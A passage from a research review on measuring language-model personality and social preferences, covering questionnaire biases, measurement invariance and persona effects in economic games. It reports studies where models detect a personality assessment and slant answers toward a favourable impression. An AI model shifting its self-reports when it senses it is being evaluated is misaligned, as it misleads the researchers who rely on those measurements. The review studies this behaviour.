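$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{F-R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

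An invented example shows what this can reveal about a persona.

| Condition | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Persona | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The persona has made the model agree more with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items without changing the trait. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report that the trait rose by 0.4, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items, with the usual reverse scoring, would report that it fell by 0.4, from 2.2 to 1.8.

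If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary questionnaire score is $\theta + (1-2p)\,b$. When half the items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels and the score equals the trait estimate. When a quarter are reverse-keyed, half the bias remains, and the persona in the table would seem to raise the trait by 0.2. The result for the lighthouse keeper in the earlier example holds up under this check, because that persona changed the bias only from −0.10 to −0.15.

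The equation is deliberately simple, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out other habits, such as a preference for extreme answers. This matters for personas because an emphatic character might choose 5 where the baseline chose 4, and 1 where the baseline chose 2. That would raise $F$ and lower $R$, so the formulas would count the change as a full point of the trait.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

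Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent and gave it the IPIP-NEO at temperature 0, with every item in a fresh conversation. They tested 46 open models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary ones from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people.

Their main test is the correlation between $F$ and $R$ across respondents. By the equation, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

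| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

The share of the differences that comes from bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this share is 84% for models and 9% for people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people, as quoted in the opening section. Leaving out the five models that repeated a single number weakens the correlations, but they stay between +0.55 and +0.74.

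These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias makes up more than 80% of any one model's answer. Bias's share would also be high if all the models had nearly the same level of the trait, which seems to be part of the explanation, since their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave an adapted Big Five inventory to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores.

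More capable models were less biased, but the problem remained. Among the open models, bias shrank only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Across personality and risk instruments together, the average size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average human. The human figure makes the models look worse by comparison because it averages over thousands of people, so those who tend to agree cancel out those who tend to disagree. The models tested were also mostly small, with a median of 7.5 billion parameters, so the 81–90% range probably overstates the problem for the models that most people use.

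The researchers then looked at 29 instruments, five from the personality inventory and 24 from a set of questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking. In a behavioural task, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky gamble "B" in half the problems and "A" in the rest. A model that favours the label "B" then looks bold in the first half and cautious in the second.

For models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items almost completely predicted how consistent an instrument appeared. Across the 29 instruments, that proportion correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 for people. Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, alpha was around zero or negative, and on one behavioural task it fell to −0.52. The pattern held when the researchers showed the model its earlier answers, flipped the order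 of the options or read the answers from token probabilities. Poor handling of negation doesn't explain the pattern either, because the correlations between $F$ and $R$ barely changed when the researchers dropped reverse-keyed items containing a negation.

In Contreras's test of 25 recent models, the BFI-44 extraversion scale had an alpha of 0.17, while its forward-keyed items alone had an alpha of 0.93. Contreras blamed a tendency to agree and used only the forward-keyed items from then on. This was the wrong response, because a tendency to agree and extraversion produce the same answers on those items, so the 0.93 may come from the bias that spoiled the full scale. The other four scales had alphas of 0.63 to 0.80 with their reverse-keyed items included, which hints that bias matters less in leading models.

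Nobody has established what causes the bias. Training that rewards agreeable answers is an obvious possible cause, but it should push all models towards agreement, and some models in this study tended to answer towards the low end of the scale.

### Does the result carry over to identities?

Meyer and colleagues used no personas, so researchers still have to test whether the result holds for two identities of one model. A persona gives the model something definite to be consistent about, which could make the trait affect its answers more than the bias does.

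GPT-4o had very high alphas on the IPIP-NEO when Serapio-García and colleagues varied its biography, although 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. If the biographies had mainly changed how readily GPT-4o agreed, alpha would have been close to zero or negative. GPT-4o's personas therefore seem to have differed mostly in how they responded to the content of the items.

The check needs no extra questions if the questionnaire already has both kinds of item. With many identities, the researcher can calculate $F$ and $R$ for each one and correlate them, as in the table above. With two, the trait changes by $(\Delta F - \Delta R)/2$ and the bias by $(\Delta F + \Delta R)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the change from one identity to the other. In the first example of an agreeable identity, agreement with the item about sympathy rose by 0.7. If agreement with the opposite item also rose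 by 0.7, the whole effect would be bias, and if it fell by 0.7, the whole effect would be a change in the trait.

### Answers that make a good impression

A balanced questionnaire does not remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people approve of. A respondent trying to make a good impression will claim to sympathise with others and deny being cold, just as a sympathetic person would. This raises $F$ and lowers $R$, so the bias increases the trait score.

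Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this bias in every model they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They gave the models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varying the number of items per batch. When the batch size went from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores on the other four traits rose. The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. Alpha, the usual measure of reliability, stayed above 0.8, so it did not reveal the bias.

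The researchers concluded that the models inferred from the questions that someone was assessing their personality. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and asking it a single question had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. Early answers in a larger batch can also influence later ones, but that can't explain the effect when there is only one question.

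A tendency to agree explains only part of the shift. The average change was 0.76 points when all items were worded positively and 0.37 when all were reversed. If agreement pushed these two figures in opposite directions by the same amount, their average of about 0.57 is the part due to desirability. This estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which could have affected the answers in other ways.

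Newer models are still easy to shift in this way. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. They wrote 50 personas with known levels of the Big Five traits and told the models to answer as each persona, either honestly or to make a really good impression. When the models answered with ordinary ratings, telling them to make a good impression moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and every shift was statistically significant.

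The researchers also tried a format that paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits. The model had to indicate which statement described the persona better, and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores also matched the personas' true profiles less closely, although the correlation usually stayed above 0.50. Some of that loss may come from collecting 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment shows that models can slant their answers when told to, but it does not show how much they do so unprompted. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that they do to some extent, as models avoided reporting less approved values such as hedonism when asked directly but revealed them when asked indirectly.

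An identity statement could also alter this bias. "You are a participant in a psychology study" describes no character traits, but it implies an assessment and so might lead a model to give more socially desirable answers. If an identity that concerns one trait, or none, shifts the scores on all five in the socially desirable direction, this bias may be the cause.

### Whether an item works the same way for everyone

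To compare scores between two groups, researchers also need measurement invariance. A test has this property if respondents with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with $X$ for the answers, $\xi$ for the trait and $g$ for the group,

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where $F$ now stands for the probability distribution of the answers. Without invariance, the same score can mean different things in the two groups.

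*Position* illustrates this with the item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading (here, its correlation with the trait) was 0.60, so openness explained about 36% of the variation in their answers. When Sühr and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the inventory 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so openness explained only about 6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the variation across 100 runs of one model without a persona is almost all sampling noise, and answers to 18 of the 60 items didn't vary at all.

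In the earlier experiment, Sühr and colleagues created real variation by giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a hundred personas. People's answers to this inventory fall into five groups that match the five traits. None of the models' answers formed these groups, although their alphas, between 0.70 and 0.94, looked acceptable. The researchers also tested how well a single underlying factor explained the answers for each trait, using an index on which 0.95 counts as a good fit. GPT-4 scored 0.78 with its earlier answers in context, and people scored 0.79. When the researchers split each trait into three narrower parts, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

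The personas may have caused some of this failure. They were short descriptions with remarks such as "I love to hike", which reveal little about how conscientious or anxious someone is. In the newer experiment by Okada and colleagues, each persona specified all five traits, and models reproduced the profiles fairly well. Although the two tests differ, this result suggests that models can keep the traits apart when the prompt specifies each one separately.

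The same study by Sühr and colleagues measured "agree bias", the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after reversal. This is exactly twice the $b$ in the formulas above. They found an agree bias of 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so $b$ is 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of a million people who had taken the test online.

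In an experiment on stated identity, the two groups may be the same model given two different identities. The questionnaire has to work the same way under both, which using the same model doesn't guarantee. For example, "I am the life of the party" may measure extraversion when the model is told it is a student, but very little when it is told it is a safety monitor.

### The dispute over human tests

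Researchers disagree about what to do with these results. In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues call for tests designed for AI. They compare the present practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They add that a match with human averages proves little. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced questionnaire will also score near the middle of the scale, where average human scores lie.

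Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, reach a similar conclusion from a literature review. They list six features of human personality traits: they are internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and they differ between individuals, influence behaviour and summarise it usefully. They find that models fully meet none of these criteria. Their case on consistency is the least convincing, because they count the adoption of prompted personas as evidence against a trait, but an actor can answer a questionnaire in character and still have a personality.

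A direct comparison in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) also favours purpose-built tests. For conversational agents, a 30-item inventory designed for humans had low reliability, and its items did not group into the five traits. A questionnaire designed for artificial personalities gave a clearer structure. The researchers caution that their sample was fairly small for one analysis.

Defenders of adapted human scales can point to repairs that work. Serapio-García and colleagues claim validity only for particular models under particular prompts. Okada and colleagues treat scores as tendencies in answering and make no claim about an inner disposition. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale on half the items, an easy repair that nobody has yet tested.

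*Personality Without Persons?* gives this camp only partial support. Big Five items adapted for language models could adequately cover the traits they were meant to measure, while the original items could not. But better wording alone does not solve the problem, because even with the adapted inventory, four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Part of the reason may be that post-training moves scores towards the desirable end, as comparisons with base models indicated.

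Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that measurement invariance is too strict a standard. Human populations from different countries often fail it, and a simulation can hardly be closer to people than people are to each other. They also argue that human scales are the right ones because the aim is to imitate humans. They want a broader measure than the strict statistical tests, one that can show whether simulations are improving. Their method compares how traits change with age in simulated and real populations, and they found that more detailed personas brought the simulated pattern closer to the real one.

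Bai and colleagues are right that a simulated person should take the test that real people take. But some of the cross-country studies they cite found partial invariance, which allowed meaningful comparisons after adjustments, whereas the answers in the persona experiment by Sühr and colleagues did not even form the expected five traits. Bai and colleagues also reject the milder checks on validity, and without these a simulation could match the human averages for the wrong reason. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) set a more reasonable standard in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, which compares GPT's answers with those of 111 Italian students. By their standard, simulated answers should reproduce people's average scores, how much people vary, and how their traits go together.

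## Running economic games and changing who the player is

Economists have run a handful of games with people for decades, so researchers who give the same games to a model can compare its choices with human results. Each game also has a simple benchmark, the choice of a player who cares only about their own payoff. But a choice that departs from it can have several motives, and an identity statement could change any of them.

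### Five games and what a choice can mean

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say $10, and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would give nothing. Since the recipient can't retaliate, researchers usually interpret a gift as a sign of generosity or a sense of fairness.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. A generous offer is harder to interpret than in the dictator game, because the proposer may fear rejection. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money, so researchers treat rejection as punishment for unfairness.

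The trust game adds a return payment. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which both players start with 12 points. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the experimenter triples the amount, and the receiver returns as much as they like. If the sender passes on all 12, the receiver holds 48, and returning half would leave both players with 24. A selfish receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects this sends nothing. The amount sent is the usual measure of trust, although a generous sender or one who likes risk would also send a lot. The amount returned measures how well the receiver repays trust.

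In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then divided equally. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave two players 10 points each per round and multiplied the pot by 1.6. A player who contributes $C$ when the two contributions total $T$ ends the round with

$$(10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

Each point contributed returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2. But if both players contribute everything, each ends with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes. Researchers use contributions to measure cooperation.

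The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two options. These are a player's payoffs, in dollars, in *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025).

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Player defects | 7 | 3 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors earn 3 each when they could have earned 5 each by cooperating. Over several rounds, cooperation is weak evidence of kindness, because even a selfish player may do best by cooperating, since this can lead the partner to cooperate too.

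### From the instructions to a scored choice

A prompt for a game contains the identity statement, the rules, the payoffs and a request for a decision. Other details vary widely. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments and found that they differed in temperature, in answer format and in whether they mentioned payment. Almost none checked that the model understood the rules.

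Researchers should check that a model understands a game's payoffs before interpreting its choices, because some models don't. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma had ten models from 2024 play 10,000 dictator games each and state how much each player would end up with. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B got the amounts right about 96% of the time, but Qwen2.5 7B did so only 5% of the time, so its choices are weak evidence of how generous it is. Ou and colleagues asked each chatbot questions about the rules beforehand and showed it worked examples if it answered wrongly.

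The answer format can change a model's choices more often than a persona does. Wang and colleagues asked for a number in double square brackets, which software can easily extract. When they replaced the free choice of a number with a list of 21 options, the average choice changed significantly in 55% of comparisons across four models and five decisions. Assigning a persona changed it in 36%. Phelps and Russell randomly varied the names and order of the options, and whether the prompt was in capitals, so that no role would benefit from a particular layout.

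In a one-shot game, the model makes a single decision in a fresh conversation. In a repeated game, the software reports the partner's choice and the payoffs after each round, and the model sees this history when it decides again. Announcing the number of rounds can affect play. Long and Teplica told their models there would be 20 rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick often contributed much less towards the end. Qwen3 did so in the last round, when it had no future cooperation to lose. In one version of their trust game, Ou and colleagues rolled a die after every round and stopped the game on a six, so the players could not know whether there would be another round.

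Economists pay human participants according to their choices, so being generous costs them money. Researchers can't pay a model, only describe a payment, and Wang and colleagues found that describing one made no substantial difference to how consistent the models' choices were. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the pot hardly affected what share of it models offered. They count this as a sign of consistent preferences, but we would also expect it if the money meant nothing to the model.

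The most awkward problem is that models have been trained on text about these games. In the dictator game that Cook and colleagues used, the partner could refuse the offer, but the model would then keep the whole pot, so it could only gain from a refusal. Microsoft's Phi 4 nevertheless justified offering 40% on the grounds that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That reasoning belongs to the ultimatum game, a famous experiment that Phi 4 apparently confused with this one, so its offer is poor evidence of how much weight it gives to fairness.

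### How much a model dislikes inequality

Fehr and Schmidt, two economists, published a formula in 1999 that turns choices like these into a measure of fairness. For two players it is

$$U = \text{own} - \alpha\,\max(\text{other}-\text{own},\,0) - \beta\,\max(\text{own}-\text{other},\,0)$$

$U$ is the value a player places on an outcome, "own" is the player's payoff, and "other" is the other person's. $\alpha$ is how much the player minds having less than the other person, and $\beta$ is how much the player minds having more. Both are zero for a purely selfish player.

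Suppose a dictator gives away $x$ dollars out of 10, up to half. The dictator keeps $10-x$ and is ahead by $10-2x$, so

$$U = (10-x) - \beta(10-2x) = 10(1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)\,x$$

If $\beta$ exceeds 0.5, $U$ rises with every dollar given up to $5, so the dictator shares equally. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, the dictator keeps everything. Giving more than $5 always lowers $U$, because it costs money and leaves the dictator with less than the recipient.

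A responder in the ultimatum game who accepts an offer of $x$, where $x$ is less than 5, gets $x - \alpha(10-2x)$. Rejecting gives zero. The responder should therefore accept if

$$x \ge \frac{10\,\alpha}{1+2\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the lowest acceptable offer is $2.50. With $\alpha = 0$, any offer will do.

The formula predicts that a dictator gives nothing or half unless $\beta$ is exactly 0.5, but people often give other amounts. According to a review that Ma cites, 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything, and the remaining two-fifths or so give other amounts. Most of the models in Ma's experiments clustered at nothing and half, so in this respect the formula describes them better than it describes people.

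Cook and colleagues fitted the formula to the choices open models made without a persona. Most of the models offered close to half the pot. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so there was no variation to fit, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little. The researchers swap the two Greek letters and report logarithms, but after conversion $\beta$ is about 0.17 for Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for the other eight models. They quote human estimates between 0.4 and 0.5 for the two parameters, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do.

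The offers support this conclusion, since more than a third of people give nothing, but the sizes of the parameters don't. A player with $\beta$ above 1 would rather burn a dollar than keep it and be a dollar further ahead, and nothing in the experiment tested that. The fitted equation also has a third unknown, $\lambda$, for randomness in the choices. In a dictator game, its predictions depend only on $(2\beta-1)/\lambda$ and $(1+2\alpha)/\lambda$, so a strong dislike of inequality with noisy choices fits exactly as well as a weaker dislike with steadier choices. For most of the models, the offers show that $\beta$ is above 0.5 but not how far above.

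Even that result depends on how the researchers described the game. When they asked Llama 4 Scout to advise the dictator, it recommended giving about 1% of the pot, and when they made it the dictator, it gave about 45%. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving about 6% as an adviser. It gave about 29% when the prompt addressed it directly as a player, and 51% when the prompt described the game from outside and then assigned it the dictator's part. Being a player or an adviser is also a stated identity, and it made a large difference for these models. An adviser has a duty to the client, so it makes sense that a model would recommend keeping money that it would give away itself.

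Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full price, so offering no discount earns the trader the most, just as giving nothing does in the dictator game. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in this version. Their written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by steering them away from the academic literature. But it also changed what a decent person would do, because people don't expect a trader to give money to a bank. The result shows that a model that is fair in the standard game won't be fair in every problem with the same mathematics, but it doesn't show that the selfish answer is the model's true preference.

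Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari that found something similar with the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 almost always cooperated when the prompt presented the players as friends, and almost never did when it presented them as, for example, two chief executives.

### Players with a human description

Ma gave each player a random profile with nine demographic details, such as age, gender, income and occupation, and one of the sixteen types from the Myers–Briggs personality test. Ma also varied the situation, such as whether the recipient was a friend or a stranger and whether the dictator could take money from the recipient as well as give it. Ma then checked whether each factor moved the model's giving in the same direction as in studies of people.

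Human studies agree on a direction for twelve of the factors, eight describing the persona and four the situation. Llama 3.1 405B matched them on ten and Qwen2.5 72B on nine. GPT-4o matched only two, both situational, and none of the eight persona features had a significant effect on how much it gave. Results were similar when the models were asked to predict what such a person would do, without taking on the role. The two larger Llama models then matched on ten factors and GPT-4o on four.

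Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity doesn't make it behave like a human. This is fair for GPT-4o but somewhat too strong for Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the direction of the human effect for seven of the eight persona features. Still, matching the direction is weak evidence of human-like behavior. With around 9,000 valid games, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, and the effects of education and gender were a few percentage points at most. The two smallest models had fewer than 800 valid games each, which may be too few to detect an effect. GPT-4o had plenty of valid games, and Ma suggests that demographics may not affect its choices because its developer trained it to avoid stereotypes.

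Cook and colleagues gave seven models much more detailed personas, using 60 fictional Americans from a set published by NVIDIA, and collected about 25,000 choices from each model. A typical persona was Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers and 1% to 6% in those of the other six models. Gemma usually gave something when it had a persona, though it gave nothing without one. Its offers also differed by about 18 percentage points depending on whether the persona was in the system prompt or the user's message.

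In the other models, the personas mostly changed how the models explained their offers. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% of the pot, which is close to what it offered without a persona. It justified the offer in the language of an accountant, saying that Kathleen valued "fairness and balance".

Wang and colleagues tried fourteen personas on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Occupations changed the average choice significantly in 48% of comparisons and demographic labels in 26%, but the occupation prompts also listed the job's tasks, so the extra text may account for some of the difference. The percentages also don't reflect the size of the change. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in every dictator game without a persona, and a very small shift from such a uniform baseline can be statistically significant.

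In a separate set of budget problems, the model divided points between itself and someone else at changing exchange rates. None of the personas significantly changed how consistent its choices were. This agrees with the 2023 study of GPT's economic rationality, in which demographic identities had little effect. Personas seem to affect what a model chooses more than how consistent its choices are.

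Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that male and female personas can shift a model's choices in the same direction from the baseline, so measuring an effect of gender requires comparing the two personas with each other.

### Telling the player to be selfish

"You are a 40-year-old woman" doesn't specify $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so to act on it the model has to have learned some connection between age, gender and generosity, which may be weak, stereotyped or missing. In an experiment that Phelps and Russell describe, Horton told GPT-3 "You only care about your own payoff". This instruction sets both parameters to zero, so the payoff table determines the answer. Newer versions of GPT-3 gave the selfish answer more often under this instruction and older ones did not, so the experiment showed which models could apply it, but it couldn't show what any of them would do unprompted.

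Phelps and Russell wrote slightly less direct roles, which avoided mentioning the payoffs. Each of four characters had three descriptions, such as a "ruthless equities trader" for the competitive one and a "selfless philanthropist" for the altruistic one. The control group combined "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment" and no description. Three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023 played dictator games one at a time, and six-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners.

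| Role | Share given in the dictator game | Rounds cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The order of the roles matches their descriptions. The differences are much larger in the dictator game, where the selfish choice is obvious. The model had more to decide in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a selfish player has to work out whether cooperating will earn it more. One of the scripted partners always defected, another always cooperated, and two copied the model's previous move, one starting with cooperation and the other with defection. In the two older versions of GPT-3.5, the selfish characters cooperated more with partners who began by cooperating. In the newest version, their cooperation did not differ significantly between partners.

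The altruistic characters changed too. In the newest version they cooperated at least 75% of the time even with a partner who always defected, while in the older versions they cooperated less with defectors. The same role prompt may therefore produce different behavior after a model update, even though both strategies fit the word "selfless".

Each role should have produced 1,620 dictator games, but the model sometimes refused to play or gave an invalid answer. The cooperative role produced 1,615 usable games and the control group produced 1,469. The 18% figure for the control group therefore leaves out about one game in eleven.

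Between November 2023 and January 2024, Ou and colleagues used the public websites of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard to ask each chatbot to play the trust game as a selfish or unselfish individual. For comparison, they used data from an earlier experiment with 82 women, selecting those who had given the least and the most in a dictator game. The table shows results for the one-shot game. Some of the figures are calculated from the differences the study reports.

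| Player | Sent: selfish | Sent: unselfish | Returned: selfish | Returned: unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | 37% |
| People | 49% | 66% | 18% | 20% |

With no persona, all three chatbots sent about half of their points, as people did, and returned 23% to 32%, compared with 17% for people. The personas made ChatGPT-4 and Claude exaggerate differences in generosity. People who differ in generosity send somewhat different amounts and return almost the same share, but Claude returned nothing with a selfish persona and more than a third with an unselfish one. The comparison isn't quite equivalent, because nobody told the women who played to be selfish, and they might also have exaggerated if told to.

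The selfish persona also behaved inconsistently. As a selfish sender, Claude sent 20% in the one-shot game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game. The larger transfer could be a sensible investment in the partner's goodwill, but Claude sent 18% when a die roll could end the game early, although the reasons for building trust were nearly the same.

Ou and colleagues also report that the chatbots hardly adapted to their partners. When people received 10% more back, they sent about 14% more in the next round, and the models showed no effect as strong or as reliable. This result is hard to interpret because there was no separate partner. Each request had a chatbot play both sides of several games, so it may have written plausible sequences of numbers instead of making one decision at a time. The chatbots also played without a persona first and retained those earlier messages, so asking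 one to play again as a selfish person strongly hinted that its answers should change.

Cook and colleagues used this kind of instruction without putting it in the final prompt. They recorded a model's internal activity for pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". The difference between the two recordings is called a control vector. Adding it to the model's activity during an ordinary dictator game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. With a strong enough push, even Gemma 3 shared. The recordings came from the currency-trading version of the game, so the effect carried over to a differently worded problem. The effect still depends on wording the researchers chose, but the player's instructions no longer indicate how much to share.

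### Proposers who change and responders who mostly don't

In the largest identity experiment with the ultimatum game, giving models a selfish personality changed what they offered but, on average, hardly changed what they accepted. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The prompts described five levels of the "Dark Factor", which psychologists use to summarise selfish and exploitative traits. The level 1 prompt read "You prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain". The level 5 prompt included "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others".

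The players divided €40. A proposer could offer an equal split or keep €32 and offer €8. A responder always faced the offer of €8.

| Level | Proposers offering an equal split | Responders accepting €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | not given |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | not given | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

Among people, the share of equal splits fell from 90% to 34% between the lowest and highest levels of the trait, so the models overreacted somewhat. Ferraz and colleagues also say that the models were more selfish than people overall, with 49% equal splits against 81%. That comparison means little because the researchers spread the models evenly over the five levels, and very selfish people are rare. The study is inconsistent about whether more selfish people accept unfair offers more or less often, so its human comparison is not useful for acceptances.

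The responders' explanations changed even though their decisions didn't change much. The models had to justify each decision briefly. From level 1 to level 5, across both roles, the share of justifications that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%, while the share that mentioned gain rose from 30% to 73%. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing the personality in their writing without a corresponding change in motivation.

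Much of this has a simpler explanation. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder who accepts €8 while the proposer keeps €32 gets $8 - 24\alpha$, so only someone with $\alpha$ above one-third should reject. The proposer's decision depends on $\beta$, how much a player minds being ahead. A ruthless character clearly has a low $\beta$, but its $\alpha$ is much less clear, since it will take the €8 if it only wants money and refuse if it hates being beaten. A kind character may also accept, to avoid harming the proposer. A model could therefore follow every one of these personalities faithfully and still accept most of the time for different reasons, which is roughly what the justifications show.

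The identity affected many responders, but its effects differed widely between models and partly cancelled out in the average. Five of the 17 models accepted every offer at every level of selfishness. In Qwen 2.5, acceptance fell sharply as the personality grew more selfish, while in some others it rose. The level of selfishness alone explained 4% of the variation in acceptances, but its interaction with the choice of model explained 26%.

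When the researchers rewrote the prompts for five models to spell out what each level of selfishness implied for the player's payoff, the correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. However, the new prompts were close to direct instructions on how to respond. In a smaller test of 800 games, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 made even more all-or-nothing choices than the open models, so a newer model doesn't necessarily give a more lifelike spread of behaviour.

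Wang and colleagues found that personas affected the responder in the ultimatum game more often than any other player. This may be consistent with the result of Ferraz and colleagues, though it looks like the opposite, because the two studies tested responders differently. Ferraz and colleagues offered a fifth of the pot, while Wang and colleagues asked for the lowest acceptable offer. Without a persona, GPT-4o always answered $1 out of $100. If a persona raised this to $10, the change would count as significant, but the model would still accept a fifth of the pot. Asking for a minimum is the better way to detect an effect of identity on responders, because a single fixed offer misses any change in the minimum that doesn't cross that offer.

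### Who the partner is

Describing the other player can affect a model's choices in a game as much as describing the model itself. In Ma's experiments, eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards than to one they would never meet, and six gave more to a friend. Both effects match human behaviour, and more models agreed with people on the effect of meeting the recipient later than on that of any other factor Ma varied.

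Another AI is the more relevant partner for AI systems that deal with each other. Long and Teplica told models either that they were playing a public goods game with "one other AI agent" or that they were playing with a model of the same name as their own. In the main experiments the second claim was false, because GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. The prompt also told each model to prioritise the collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games.

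The table shows how many more points per round, out of 10, a model contributed when the prompt gave its partner the model's own name. In each column, both players had the same instruction. For the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons.

| Model | First: collective | First: rules only | First: selfish | Second: collective | Second: rules only | Second: selfish |
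|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, selfish models contributed two to three points more when playing with a supposed copy of themselves, and public-spirited models contributed less. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result for the selfish pairs, but the table and the rest of the text don't support it.) The selfish models may have contributed more because they expected a copy to reason exactly as they did and so match their choice, in which case contributing would earn them more points. It is harder to explain why the public-spirited models contributed less.

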